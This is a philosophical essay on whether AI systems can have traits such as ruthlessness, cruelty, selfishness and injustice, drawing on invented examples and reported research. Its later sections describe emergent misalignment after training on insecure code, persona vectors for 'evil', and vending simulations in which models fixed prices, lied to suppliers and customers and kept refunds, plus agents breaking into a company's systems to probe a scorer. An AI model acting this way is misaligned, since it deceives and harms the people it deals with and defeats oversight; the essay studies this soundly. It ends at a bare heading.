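A ruthless agent pursues a goal without being restrained by the harm to others. "Ruth" is an old word for pity, but a person can be ruthless without having any pity to suppress. Some ruthless people do feel pity and override it, like a general who weeps over the town he is about to shell. A landlord who evicts a family in January and feels no pity for them is no less ruthless.

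A sceptic could set a weaker condition for ruthlessness. Nobody calls a stone blind, because blindness is a lack of sight in the sort of thing that normally has it. If ruthlessness is likewise a lack of pity in the sort of thing that normally feels it, the landlord is ruthless and Tesber isn't.

This is a better objection, but it assumes that pity is what ruthless people lack. A surgeon might lose all capacity for pity and still stop an operation as soon as it started to do more harm than good, even when finishing it would make her famous. She wouldn't be ruthless, because she would still treat harm to a patient as a reason to stop. Pity is probably the usual reason people treat harm this way, but it isn't the only one. A taxi that braked because it wanted to avoid hurting people would not be ruthless either, even if it felt no more than Tesber does.

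A ruthless agent isn't restrained by the harm itself, even if the cost of repairs would deter it. It must also represent the harm, which the lodger's thermostat could not do. For the same reason, a robot mower that runs over a hedgehog it cannot detect isn't ruthless, however bad the result.

Ruthlessness comes in degrees, and one could measure it by changing the stakes. Suppose that stopping costs a taxi £4 in lost fares. If it would drive on into a branch, a dog or a man, and only the likely damage to its bumper could change its decision, it is about as ruthless as a taxi can be. A taxi that would stop for the man at a cost of £4 but not £400 is less ruthless, though still dangerous.

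"Ruthless" is not always a criticism. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Nagel argues that public institutions sometimes license ruthlessness. They serve large numbers of people, so those who act for them should care more about overall results, and be more impartial, than private individuals need to be. This can justify methods that would be wrong in private life. But Nagel thinks a role can excuse only so much. Taking a job as a Mafia killer doesn't give someone a duty to shoot gamblers who can't pay their debts. And although officials should use their power mainly for the people their office serves, they are still bound by prohibitions on harming everyone else.

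A finance minister who closes one hospital to save three might be ruthless in this defensible way. She has presumably weighed the harm before accepting it, so calling her "ruthless" may be an exaggeration. Tesber's role provides no such defence, because nobody could justify a taxi service that kills people to save time.

A cruel agent, by contrast, treats the suffering of others as a reason in favour of what it does. Babila steps on your foot in order to hurt you, so she would have failed if you had been wearing steel-capped boots. One way to tell cruelty from ruthlessness is to offer an agent two equally effective ways of getting what it wants, one of which hurts more. A cruel agent picks the more painful one, while a merely ruthless agent has no preference. A cruel agent need not enjoy the result. Someone who hurts you out of a grim sense of duty to avenge her brother can still be cruel.

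People also use "cruel" more loosely, for example of someone who leaves a dog chained up without water because he can't be bothered to fill the bowl. Cruelty in this sense is close to callousness, and a machine could be cruel for much the same reasons it could be ruthless.

It is harder for a machine to be cruel in the strict sense than to be ruthless, because a ruthless machine only has to disregard the harm it does, while a cruel one has to want suffering itself. A combat drone that wants to kill people isn't cruel if painless deaths would suit it just as well. A prison robot that wanted the inmates to suffer would be a better candidate, but it would have to want their suffering and not just the signs of it. If a recording of screams would satisfy the robot, it doesn't want anyone to suffer. So Véliz's argument that understanding pain takes experience of pain threatens the idea of a cruel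 machine more than that of a ruthless one.

### Selfish, or ruthless on someone else's behalf

Selfish people give their own interests too much weight. Eating your own lunch while a colleague is slightly hungry isn't selfish, but it probably is if she hasn't eaten for two days and you have three sandwiches. So a machine can be selfish only if it has interests of its own and too little concern for anyone else's.

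"Interest" can mean two things. You take an interest in whatever you want or care about, and something is in your interest if it is good for you. Tesber takes an interest in profit, at least if it has desires. But profit is in Tesber's interest only if Tesber has a welfare, meaning that things can be good or bad for it. If welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, a machine that feels nothing has none. If it consists of getting what you want, Tesber may have some.

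Acting on your own desires isn't enough to make you selfish, even on the theory that getting what you want is good for you. A woman who gives her savings to a donkey sanctuary is doing what she wants, but we wouldn't call her selfish. Selfishness depends on whom you want to benefit. If Tesber wants its owner to make as much money as possible, it is ruthless on her behalf, like a bailiff on a fixed wage who will do anything to recover his employer's money. If anyone in the story is selfish, it may be the owner, provided she knew what the taxi would do.

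People, too, are often ruthless without being selfish, or selfish without being ruthless. Nagel points out that the public expects officials not to use their power to enrich themselves, and that their personal honesty then leaves them remarkably free to do terrible things in office. An official who returns every gift and signs an order to bomb a city is ruthless, but he may not be selfish. Nagel adds that holding power is itself a great personal pleasure, so such officials may benefit more than they admit. We have no similar reason to suspect Tesber of benefiting personally. Selfishness without ruthlessness is even more familiar, since plenty of people always take the biggest slice of cake but would never hurt anyone to get it.

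Whether to call Tesber selfish depends on what it wants. Suppose one owner has two taxis, and one of them jams the other's signal to steal its fares, even though this lowers the owner's total profit. This taxi wants its own takings to be as large as possible, which is a desire about itself, not about its owner's wealth. That makes it much more tempting to call the taxi selfish, even if the takings do it no good.

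The comparison with a miser supports this. He hoards money he will never spend, makes himself wretched and refuses to help his sick brother. The money does him no good, but he is plainly selfish. So perhaps an agent can be selfish merely by putting its own possession of something ahead of other people's needs. But things can be good or bad for a miser, and most people probably think he is trying to look after himself and doing it badly. If nothing could be good or bad for the taxi, it isn't looking after itself, even badly. I think that difference makes it doubtful, though not clearly false, that the taxi is selfish.

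A machine that wants to keep itself going is probably a better candidate for selfishness. A hospital delivery robot might unplug a patient's ventilator to charge its own battery. If it does this only to deliver its medicines on time, it is ruthless on behalf of the hospital's other patients. If it wants to keep running for its own sake, and would do the same with no deliveries left to make, it is at least acting for itself. Whether it has interests in the full sense still depends on what welfare is, and the argument about feeling matters a great deal to that question. One could accept that an unfeeling machine is ruthless and still reasonably deny that anything is ever good for it.

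### Unjust outcomes, unjust acts and unjust agents

If a woman's will gets lost in the post and her money goes to a nephew she detested instead of the friend she promised it to, the outcome might be unjust even though nobody did anything unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice as a Virtue* (2002) describes the philosopher David Wiggins's distinction between just outcomes, in which people get what they are due, the disposition to promote such outcomes, and the condition of a political community that brings them about. An unjust disposition is a vice, and attributability concerns vices.

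According to *A Defense of Aristotelian Justice* (Jagannathan, 2024), Aristotle allows that someone can act unjustly without being an unjust person. A teacher who loses her temper and marks one pupil down might be an example, especially if she corrects the mark the next morning. So a program that refuses people loans they should have had may not have treated them unjustly, and even if it did, it may not be unjust in the way a person can be.

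Aristotle also distinguishes a general sense of justice, which covers all the virtues as they affect other people, from a particular virtue of fairness. He associates the vice opposed to fairness with *pleonexia*, usually translated as "greed" but literally a desire to have more. It concerns goods such as honour, money and safety. Bernard Williams's *Justice as a Virtue* (1981) calls these goods divisible, because when one person gets more of them, another typically gets less.

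Aristotle compares a man who commits adultery for gain and makes money from it with one who does it from appetite and loses money. He regards the first as unjust and the second as self-indulgent. He counts as unjust both people who are greedy for more than their share of good things and people who take less than their share of something bad. A soldier who always arranges for somebody else to stand guard could therefore be unjust without wanting to own anything.

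Williams rejects the idea that injustice has a single motive, such as greed. If injustice always came from greed, it would be hard for a lending program to be unjust, because it takes no share of what it distributes. As Jagannathan reports his criticism, people can also act unjustly out of "laziness or frivolity", and unjust people share a "settled indifference". On this view, they lack a motive that just people have, and it doesn't much matter which other motive they act on instead. Mark LeBar develops the criticism by arguing that unjust people lack respect for persons.

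Jagannathan replies that Aristotle was not trying to define injustice by its motive, and that the passage about adultery shows only that an act which looks like one vice can come from another. He concedes that indifference can lead to unfair allocations, but thinks that officials who knowingly make them usually want something from doing so, perhaps gratitude or revenge, since it is otherwise hard to see why they would do it.

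A housing officer might give flats to the applicants with the neatest forms because he finds the others tiresome to read. He takes no bribes and bears no grudges. Jagannathan could say that the officer is avoiding his share of a burden, which Aristotle's account already covers. That works for the officer, but only because people find work tiresome and usually need some inducement to do their jobs unfairly. A program needs no inducement. If fairness isn't among its goals, it will allocate flats by neatness whenever that serves the goals it has. So even if Jagannathan is right about Aristotle, Williams gives the better account of how a machine could be unjust.

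Jagannathan raises another difficulty. He thinks Aristotle's account should be modified somewhat to explain injustice primarily by how people relate to other members of their political community, with whom they share the benefits and burdens of social life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* similarly notes that philosophers use "fairness" for questions about both distribution and how one person ought to relate to another. If injustice is a defect in relations between members of a political community, a lending program could cause injustice but not be guilty of it, because it isn't a member.

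But requiring membership of whoever does the distributing seems too strict. Two countries might ask a foreign judge to divide a river's water between them, and she could be unjust to one of them even though she belongs to neither and gets none of the water. A program can also have the job of deciding who gets what.

### Unequal regard in a lending system

If a program can be unjust, we need a way to tell when it is. Unequal results are the obvious evidence, but people disagree about which results matter, as they did over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica treated unequal error rates between groups as a sign of unfairness. The tool's makers replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning roughly that defendants with a given score reoffended at the same rate in each group. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*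 (2021) discusses many such criteria, and impossibility results show that a system generally can't satisfy all of them at once.

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King locate fairness in a decision-maker's relative concern for different groups, not in the results. They base this on Strawson's idea that resentment and indignation respond to violations of a demand for goodwill. On this view, people demand that others care about them, and good results are no substitute. They also draw on the economist Gary Becker, who analysed discrimination by employers as a preference that shows in what employers will give up to satisfy it.

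The rest of their argument is about how unequal concern can show in decisions. Any decision-maker who acts on uncertain predictions will make mistakes, and must in effect decide how bad each kind of mistake is. These attitudes to error determine its threshold, which is how sure it must be before it acts. If it cares less about mistakes that hurt one group, it will use a different threshold for that group.

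#### An example with numbers

The following example is invented. A lending system estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will repay. Let *b* be how bad the system counts a loan that the borrower doesn't repay, and let *w* be how bad it counts refusing someone who would have repaid. The expected cost of lending is (1 − *p*)*b*, and the expected cost of refusing is *pw*. The system does best by its own lights if it lends whenever refusing has the higher expected cost, which is when

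*p* > *b* / (*b* + *w*).

Suppose the applicants come from two parts of a city, Northside and Southside. The system sets *b* at 4 for everyone. It sets *w* at 4 for Northside, so it lends when *p* is above 4/8, or 0.5. For Southside it sets *w* at 1, so it lends only when *p* is above 4/5, or 0.8. It treats wrongly refusing a Southside applicant as a quarter as bad as wrongly refusing a Northside one.

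Suppose 100 people apply from each side, with the same range of scores, and the scores are accurate for both groups.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants per group | Would repay | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | Lends | Lends |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | Lends | Refuses |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | Refuses | Refuses |

In each group, 70 people would repay. The system wrongly refuses 6 of them in Northside (about 9%) and 34 in Southside (about 49%). Southside's higher threshold saves money, since the system makes only 4 bad loans there, compared with 16 in Northside. But avoiding those 12 bad loans means refusing 28 more people who would have repaid. The system accepts this trade-off only in Southside, because it gives wrongful refusals there less weight.

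Another system uses the same weights and the same threshold of 0.5 for both groups. This time Southside has more applicants with low scores, perhaps because employers there pay badly: 20 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 40 have a 70% chance and 40 have a 30% chance. The system wrongly refuses 12 of the 58 Southside applicants who would repay, or about 21%, compared with 9% in Northside, as before. The results are unequal, and they may also be unjust if the low pay in Southside is unjust. But the system gives a wrongful refusal the same weight in both groups, so the results don't show that it cares less about Southside.

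In both versions, the scores are calibrated and the error rates are unequal. We can't tell from either statistic which system has the unequal regard, but we can tell from the thresholds, which is an advantage of the approach.

#### What a threshold can and can't show

Thresholds are still imperfect evidence, because a threshold reveals only the ratio of *w* to *b*. If Southside loans were four times as large, a bad one might count as 16 instead of 4. A system that set *w* at 4 for both groups would then use a threshold of 16/20 in Southside, which is also 0.8. The higher threshold would then reflect the size of the loans, not a lower regard for the people.

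Equal thresholds can also mask unequal regard. If Southside loans were a quarter of the size, so that a bad one counted as 1, a system that set *w* at 1 there would use the same threshold of 0.5 as in Northside, but it would still give wrongful refusals in Southside a quarter of the weight it gave them in Northside.

A threshold can also be set without using the weights. Lecture slides from Princeton University describe a rule that takes the top 20 cases, so the threshold is whatever score the twentieth case has. A lender can also show a lack of regard before it applies any threshold. It might know that its scores are much less accurate for Southside and never collect the information that would improve them.

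The more basic problem is that Babic and Johnson King need the weights to express something like concern, but *w* might measure only the interest a bank forgoes when it refuses a good customer. A higher *w* for Northside would then show that Northside customers are more profitable, not that the system cares about them. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King deny that decision algorithms make normative judgments in the usual sense, but hold that algorithms can tend to regard things "as having evaluative significance".

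This is plausible if the system gives weight to applicants' losses, such as being unable to repair a roof, but less weight in Southside. It is much less plausible if the system treats applicants only as sources of interest payments. One could test which is true by making refusals more harmful to the applicants while keeping the bank's profits the same. If the thresholds never change, the system wasn't counting the applicants' losses.

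A system that counts only profit might therefore have no concern for anyone. On an account of fairness as relative concern, it seems to treat the two groups equally, because its concern for both is zero. Williams would still have a reason to call it unjust, since it is indifferent to whether people get what is due to them. Both descriptions can be right. The system favours neither group, but it would favour either if that became profitable. Similarly, Tesber would have run over anyone lying in that lane, so its action shows ruthlessness but not unequal regard.

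Babic and Johnson King also think resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses to an algorithm's unequal concern, which goes further than attributability blame. One can accept their claims about thresholds and leave open whether a refused applicant should resent the software.

Feeling has little to do with any of this. A loan officer might like Southside people and still treat wrongly refusing one as unimportant. He would have the same fault as a system that sets *w* at 1, provided the system's weights express regard for the applicants. On these analyses, feeling is most likely to matter to selfishness and strict cruelty.

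| Word | What it requires | Is feeling required? | Machine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | A goal, some representation of the harm done in pursuing it, and little or no check from that harm | No, unless having goals or caring requires feeling | Tesber meets the requirements. The mower that can't detect the hedgehog doesn't. |
| Cruel (strict sense) | A desire that others suffer | Perhaps, if only something that has felt pain can want others to feel it | The prison robot meets the requirement only if a recording of screams wouldn't satisfy it. The drone that is content with painless deaths doesn't. |
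| Selfish | Interests of one's own and a tendency to give them too much weight | Perhaps, if only things that feel have interests | The robot that unplugs the ventilator just to keep itself running may meet the requirements. A taxi that wants only its owner's profit doesn't. |
| Unjust | A disposition to distribute benefits or burdens with unequal regard for people, or with no regard for what is due to them | No, if regard can consist in the weight given to people's losses | The lender that discounts Southside applicants' losses meets the requirement. A lender that gives everyone's losses proper and equal weight doesn't, even if its results are unequal. |

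## Whether AI systems have stable traits, and what has them

By stipulation, the lender discounts Southside applicants' losses and Tesber wants profit. But nobody can stipulate what a real system cares about. People who call a language model ruthless have usually seen or read about something it did and inferred what it cares about from that. They tend to confuse judging the act ruthless with judging the model ruthless, though the second judgment requires much more evidence.

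### A ruthless act and a ruthless agent

We can judge an act ruthless by knowing only what moved the agent at the time. Suppose a taxi's software picks a goal at random before each trip, profit one time in ten and everyone's safety otherwise. On a profit trip, it runs over a man for the same reason Tesber did. The act is as ruthless as Tesber's, but on most trips the same taxi would have stopped. A trait is a lasting disposition to be moved by some considerations and not by others, and one trip is weak evidence of that.

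An agent can be ruthless without acting ruthlessly most of the time. A man who would drive over a stranger on one night in ten is ruthless, however he behaves on the other nine. Bad traits generally require less consistency than good ones. Someone who deals fairly nine times in ten and cheats the tenth time is dishonest. So a ruthless agent has to be likely to act ruthlessly again in similar circumstances, but not in all circumstances, whereas a kind agent has to remain kind despite at least some sacrifice and temptation.

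Situationists think we ascribe character traits to people far too readily, because their behavior depends much more on the situation than we suppose. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued this around 2000, using experiments in social psychology. In one of the best known, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Most of the students with time to spare offered help, but very few of those told they were late did. Harman doubted that people have ordinary character traits at all. Doris allowed for narrow ones, so that someone might be reliably honest with friends about money without being honest in general.

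If they are right, a callous act is usually poor evidence of a callous person, and it can hardly be better evidence of a callous machine. But we could still judge individual acts. A student who walked past because he didn't care about the man showed indifference that morning, however he behaved the rest of the week.

Language models are easier to study than students in one respect. Researchers routinely put the same model in the same situation many times, with no memory of the earlier trials, which they could not do with a student walking past a doorway.

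### Generous in one game and not in the next

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had language models play economic games, 100 times per model and game. In their public goods game, each of four players either keeps some points or puts them in a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. If each player starts with 100 points, a player who contributes them adds 200 to the payout but gets back only 50, losing 50 overall, while each of the others gains 50. Each player does best by keeping the points, but if all four keep them, each ends up with 100 instead of the 200 they would get if all contributed.

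In a public goods game, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers without reasoning first, contributed in 96% of trials. When Li and Shirado had it reason in 15 steps, it contributed in 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also cut the rate by more than half. They then compared four models with counterparts that reason at length before answering. These models also played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give the other, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it.

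| Model (without / with reasoning) | Average share given away, dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma, out of 100 | Contributed in public goods game, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

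Reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair, but for Claude it made little difference in two of the three games. DeepSeek V3 gave almost half of its money to a player who could do nothing in return, but betrayed its partner in 97 out of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Li and Shirado cite research that people who are generous in one such game tend to be generous in the others. If so, V3 lacks the single trait of generosity that those people have, though it behaves very predictably within each game.

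"Greed" is also a stronger word than the results support. Points do a model no good, so its play isn't selfish in the full sense unless it has interests that the points serve. It might be treating the game as a puzzle with a correct answer, as an economics student would in an exam. One of the reasoning sequences GPT-4o produced for itself ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, which suggests that it had already decided the puzzle was about self-interest. The results also don't show that o1 was hostile to other players. When it could give up points to punish someone for failing to cooperate with a third player, it did so in 59 trials, against 98 for GPT-4o. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 withdraws from helping, whether directly or by enforcing norms.

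o1 also responded to company. In a repeated version of the public goods game, its contributions rose when it played with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o's fell. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average over ten rounds, and groups of o1 earned 740. A disposition that bends towards what other players do is still a disposition, but a single cooperation rate doesn't describe it well. These models also date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are no guide to how current ones would play.

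Researchers could instead ask the models what they are like. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models two standard questionnaires, on self-regulation and on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and neuroticism. They asked each question 27 times, varying the instructions and the randomness of the output. For 12 models trained as assistants, they then compared the answers with the models' behaviour in tasks from psychology. One task was a card game in which the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Another tested for a form of sycophancy by checking whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after learning that the user disagreed.

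Models trained as assistants described themselves much more consistently than models without that training, but their descriptions rarely predicted their behaviour. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but left its sycophancy almost unchanged. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

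This is good evidence against relying on a model's description of its own character. It is weaker evidence that models have no character, because a model that gives way to every user who disagrees is reliably sycophantic, however it answers a questionnaire. Han and colleagues also test whether traits correlate in models as they do in people, but a model's traits might be stable and correlate differently. They tested only models that don't reason before answering, so the finding may not hold for the reasoning models that developers now sell as agents.

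### Training that changes more than it should

A trait should show up in circumstances unlike the ones that revealed it. Researchers found evidence by accident that something in language models works this way. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) recounts that Jan Betley was training a model on insecure code for an unrelated experiment when he asked it about its alignment, roughly whether its aims were good. It answered that it was misaligned. Betley and colleagues (2025) then trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes. The resulting model expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did none of this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

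Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model learns from human writing to predict what many sorts of character would say. When further training rewards it for putting security holes in a customer's code, the model becomes more like the characters who would do that, such as malicious ones, who would also say unpleasant things in unrelated conversations. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer has this broad effect, because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

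So training seems to follow the distinction between Babila and Abegail. How the model's character changes depends on what an act would show about whoever did it, not on the act itself.

Other researchers have repeated the result on open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the effect appears in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A very small addition to a model's weights can produce it. An affected model may still refuse direct requests for help with something harmful, so the training has not simply removed its safeguards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, and that the model's internal activity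 before the narrow training helps to predict which answers will turn bad. Situationists would expect similar unevenness in people. These results support the existence of the effect in several model families, but they don't establish how the most capable commercial models of 2026 would respond to the same training.

#### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal cause. As Beckmann and Butlin and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describe the method, they instructed a model to show a trait in some conversations and to suppress it in others, and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that pass between its layers. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

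*v* = (average when showing the trait) − (average when suppressing it)

The resulting persona vector, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can "steer" the model by replacing an activation *h* with *h* + *αv* as it answers. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative *α* weakens it. In two open models, Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and in further work for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. They also used the vectors to predict how narrow training would change a model's personality. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* compares them loosely to parts of the brain.

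Changing a persona vector changes a machine's behaviour, so the vector is not just a summary of that behaviour. This bears on an objection to attributing desires to machines, that "it wants profit" might only summarise what a machine does. A persona vector also affects answers on many subjects at once, roughly as one would expect of a trait. However, the traits are not cleanly separate. Beckmann and Butlin note that the vectors for different traits tend to shift together during training.

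A sceptic could say that the "evil" vector makes a model talk like a villain without giving it a villain's concerns. Some evidence supports this view. A model with a strong evil vector names Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner, as a clichéd villain would. Marks and colleagues report a study in which the feature most responsible for emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's training text. But a model that is only portraying an evil character can still do harm. One of the models Beckmann and Butlin describe became "evil" after learning to answer a coding question with a command that deletes all the files in a folder, and a user who ran that command would lose those files.

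### The vending machines

Tests in which a model pursues a goal over a long period are better evidence of ruthlessness than dinner invitations. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs one called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and handles customers' refund requests. The score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs.

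Manthorpe's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the model, running a vending machine business, was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, turned $500 into about $8,017, while the runner-up, Gemini 3 Pro, made about $5,478. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, exploited another player in a desperate situation, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and, after thinking it over, kept the money. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* called the model "a very ruthless, but successful, capitalist".

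#### The instruction

The instruction may not fully explain the ruthlessness. Someone whose boss tells her to do whatever it takes to win a contract doesn't usually conclude that she may forge a rival's bid. She understands that the boss was exaggerating, or that the boss can't give her permission to cheat other people. But perhaps the model took its instructions literally, and what looks like indifference to customers was only a mistake about what they allowed.

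Later models make this explanation less convincing. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and that the company found none of the deceptive behaviour it had seen before. Opus 4.8 also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then describes the old tactics returning in Fable 5, another Claude model, which told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price when none had. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

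If models that face much the same test behave so differently, the test can't fully explain what the worst of them do. We would say the same to a situationist who explained the theology students' behavior entirely by their hurry, if some hurried students always stopped to help and others never did. The comparison doesn't show what the differences between the models consist in. Opus 4.8 might care more about honesty, or its developers, after reading about Opus 4.6, might just have trained it into a habit of avoiding lies.

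One could vary the instruction to find out how much it contributed. A model that stops lying when it is merely told to run a profitable business is ruthless only when it has been given permission. That is a real trait, and a dangerous one in an employee, but it is narrower than the one described in the headlines.

#### The stated reasons

A model's working notes can show what it took into account. Fable 5 wrote that it saw a chance to profit from a competitor by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a later test, Claude Opus 5 noticed that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies and cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. This rules out the excuse that it was unaware of any problem, but doesn't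 show that it noticed customers would pay more. The evidence for ruthlessness would be stronger if the model had noted how the scheme would harm other people and then disregarded it.

Han and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution about anything models write about themselves, but they apply less directly here. In a questionnaire, a model describes its character, whereas it writes these notes in the middle of a task, and they help to shape its next step. The notes can still mislead, because a model can write down a reason that had little to do with what it did. They are more credible when they fit the model's conduct. Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, and TechRepublic reports that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs, which is what one would expect of an agent that counts a refund purely as a cost.

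Some behaviour that sounds ruthless in such reports is not. In the same test, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rival machines, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) explains that the models agreed on prices by email, under pseudonyms, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Breaking a price-fixing agreement is treacherous to the other sellers, but it lowers prices for customers.

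Evidence of motive can change how we judge much more serious conduct. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the testing organisation METR, concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. "Thieving" then seems the wrong word for them, though "indifferent to whom they harmed" may still be accurate.

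#### Knowing that it is a simulation

Manthorpe also reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. If it was sure of this when it kept the $3.50, it believed there was no customer to lose the money. Keeping the money would then be no worse than refusing to ease up on a losing chess opponent, and a model might reasonably treat its final balance as a score.

However, the belief matters only if it changed what the model did. If the model would also have kept a real customer's money, its conduct in the simulation harmed nobody but is still good evidence of a bad trait. If it lies only when it is convinced that nobody is there, it is much less worrying than the reports suggest. Researchers could test this by varying only the evidence that the customers are real. A model that starts paying refunds when the customers seem real is treating their loss as a reason to pay, or is at least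 responding to the risk that someone might complain.

The model's conduct is worse if it was only partly confident that the customer wasn't real. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the customer was real, it knowingly risked cheating somebody for $3.50, which seems ruthless in a small way.

So it is fair to call some of this conduct ruthless if the models had goals and weren't confident that everyone they cheated was imaginary. Whether a model is itself ruthless depends on what it does under other instructions, with customers it takes to be real, and on what "the model" refers to.

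### What has the trait

Suppose a bank uses one language model for two jobs, with different instructions for each. In the first job, it is a helper that patiently and thoughtfully guides bereaved customers through closing an account. In the second, it is a debt collector that threatens a widower with an eviction the bank has no power to carry out, because frightened people pay sooner. The helper and the collector have identical weights and may be running at the same time.

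*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the model, the instance or the persona. The verdict on the bank depends on which boundary is used.

#### The trained model

The model is a mathematical function, fixed by its design and its weights. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers (2025) gives three reasons not to identify it with the thing we talk to. It is an abstract object that nobody ever has to run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description fits it. The first is also a good reason not to attribute traits to the model, much as we wouldn't call a recipe salty in the way that a bowl of soup is.

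We could avoid this problem by talking about the model as the bank runs it. The third reason is less persuasive for traits than it looks, because people also behave differently in different settings. A bailiff who is gentle with his children and brutal with debtors is still one man, and presumably not a kind one if his kindness disappears whenever he puts on his uniform. If the model is a single agent, the same reasoning applies. Its concern for the bereaved was never strong enough to count against an instruction, so the helper's patience doesn't express good will. The model isn't exactly ruthless either, since it pursues no goal of its own across both jobs. It is more like a clerk who will do anything in the manual. "Unprincipled" is probably the best word for that, and it is a serious criticism if the running model is an agent.

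A particular computer is a worse candidate for the thing that has the traits. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, a provider may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. If the traits belonged to the chip, it might be patient and menacing in the same second, and three machines with nothing else in common might produce the replies a widower hears.

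#### One conversation

Chalmers favours entities bound to conversations, such as the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping basket, which is real and lasts between clicks although no single computer contains it. On this view, the kind helper in one conversation and the callous collector in another are different agents, and the character of one has no bearing on the character of the other.

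This gives the most natural verdict on the bank, but it depends on a conversation being unified enough to be an agent, which Jonathan Birch denies. As Beckmann and Butlin describe his view, little connects one step of the processing to the next except the transcript, so the lasting character we seem to meet is an illusion. They reply that much more is carried forward, because at each new word the model uses stored results from its processing of all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 such links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). Some of them carry something like a plan. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and steered the words towards it.

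If a plan to rhyme can persist in this way, presumably a plan to frighten someone into paying can too. That seems enough for a callous act. It is less clear that it is enough for a trait, since a conversation may last only four minutes, though short-lived things can still have dispositions. A glass dropped on the day it leaves the factory was already fragile. Some runs also last a long time, as the vending year does. The main difficulty is practical, because we learn whether the collector is callous or only acted callously once by comparing it with other conversations under the same instructions, and we are then already treating those conversations as evidence about something more general than a single conversation.

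The model running a conversation can also change partway through. Chalmers prefers to speak of a thread, a series of virtual instances that take over from one another. Beckmann and Butlin hold that a change of model brings in a new mind, because the new model can't use the old one's stored results and has to build its own from the transcript. Suppose the bank switches a debtor's conversation to a cheaper model after ten minutes, and the threats begin. On Chalmers's view, one agent became callous, while on Beckmann and Butlin's, a callous agent replaced a decent one. The second view seems better for judging character, since nothing that drove the first model's behavior explains the threats.

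#### The role

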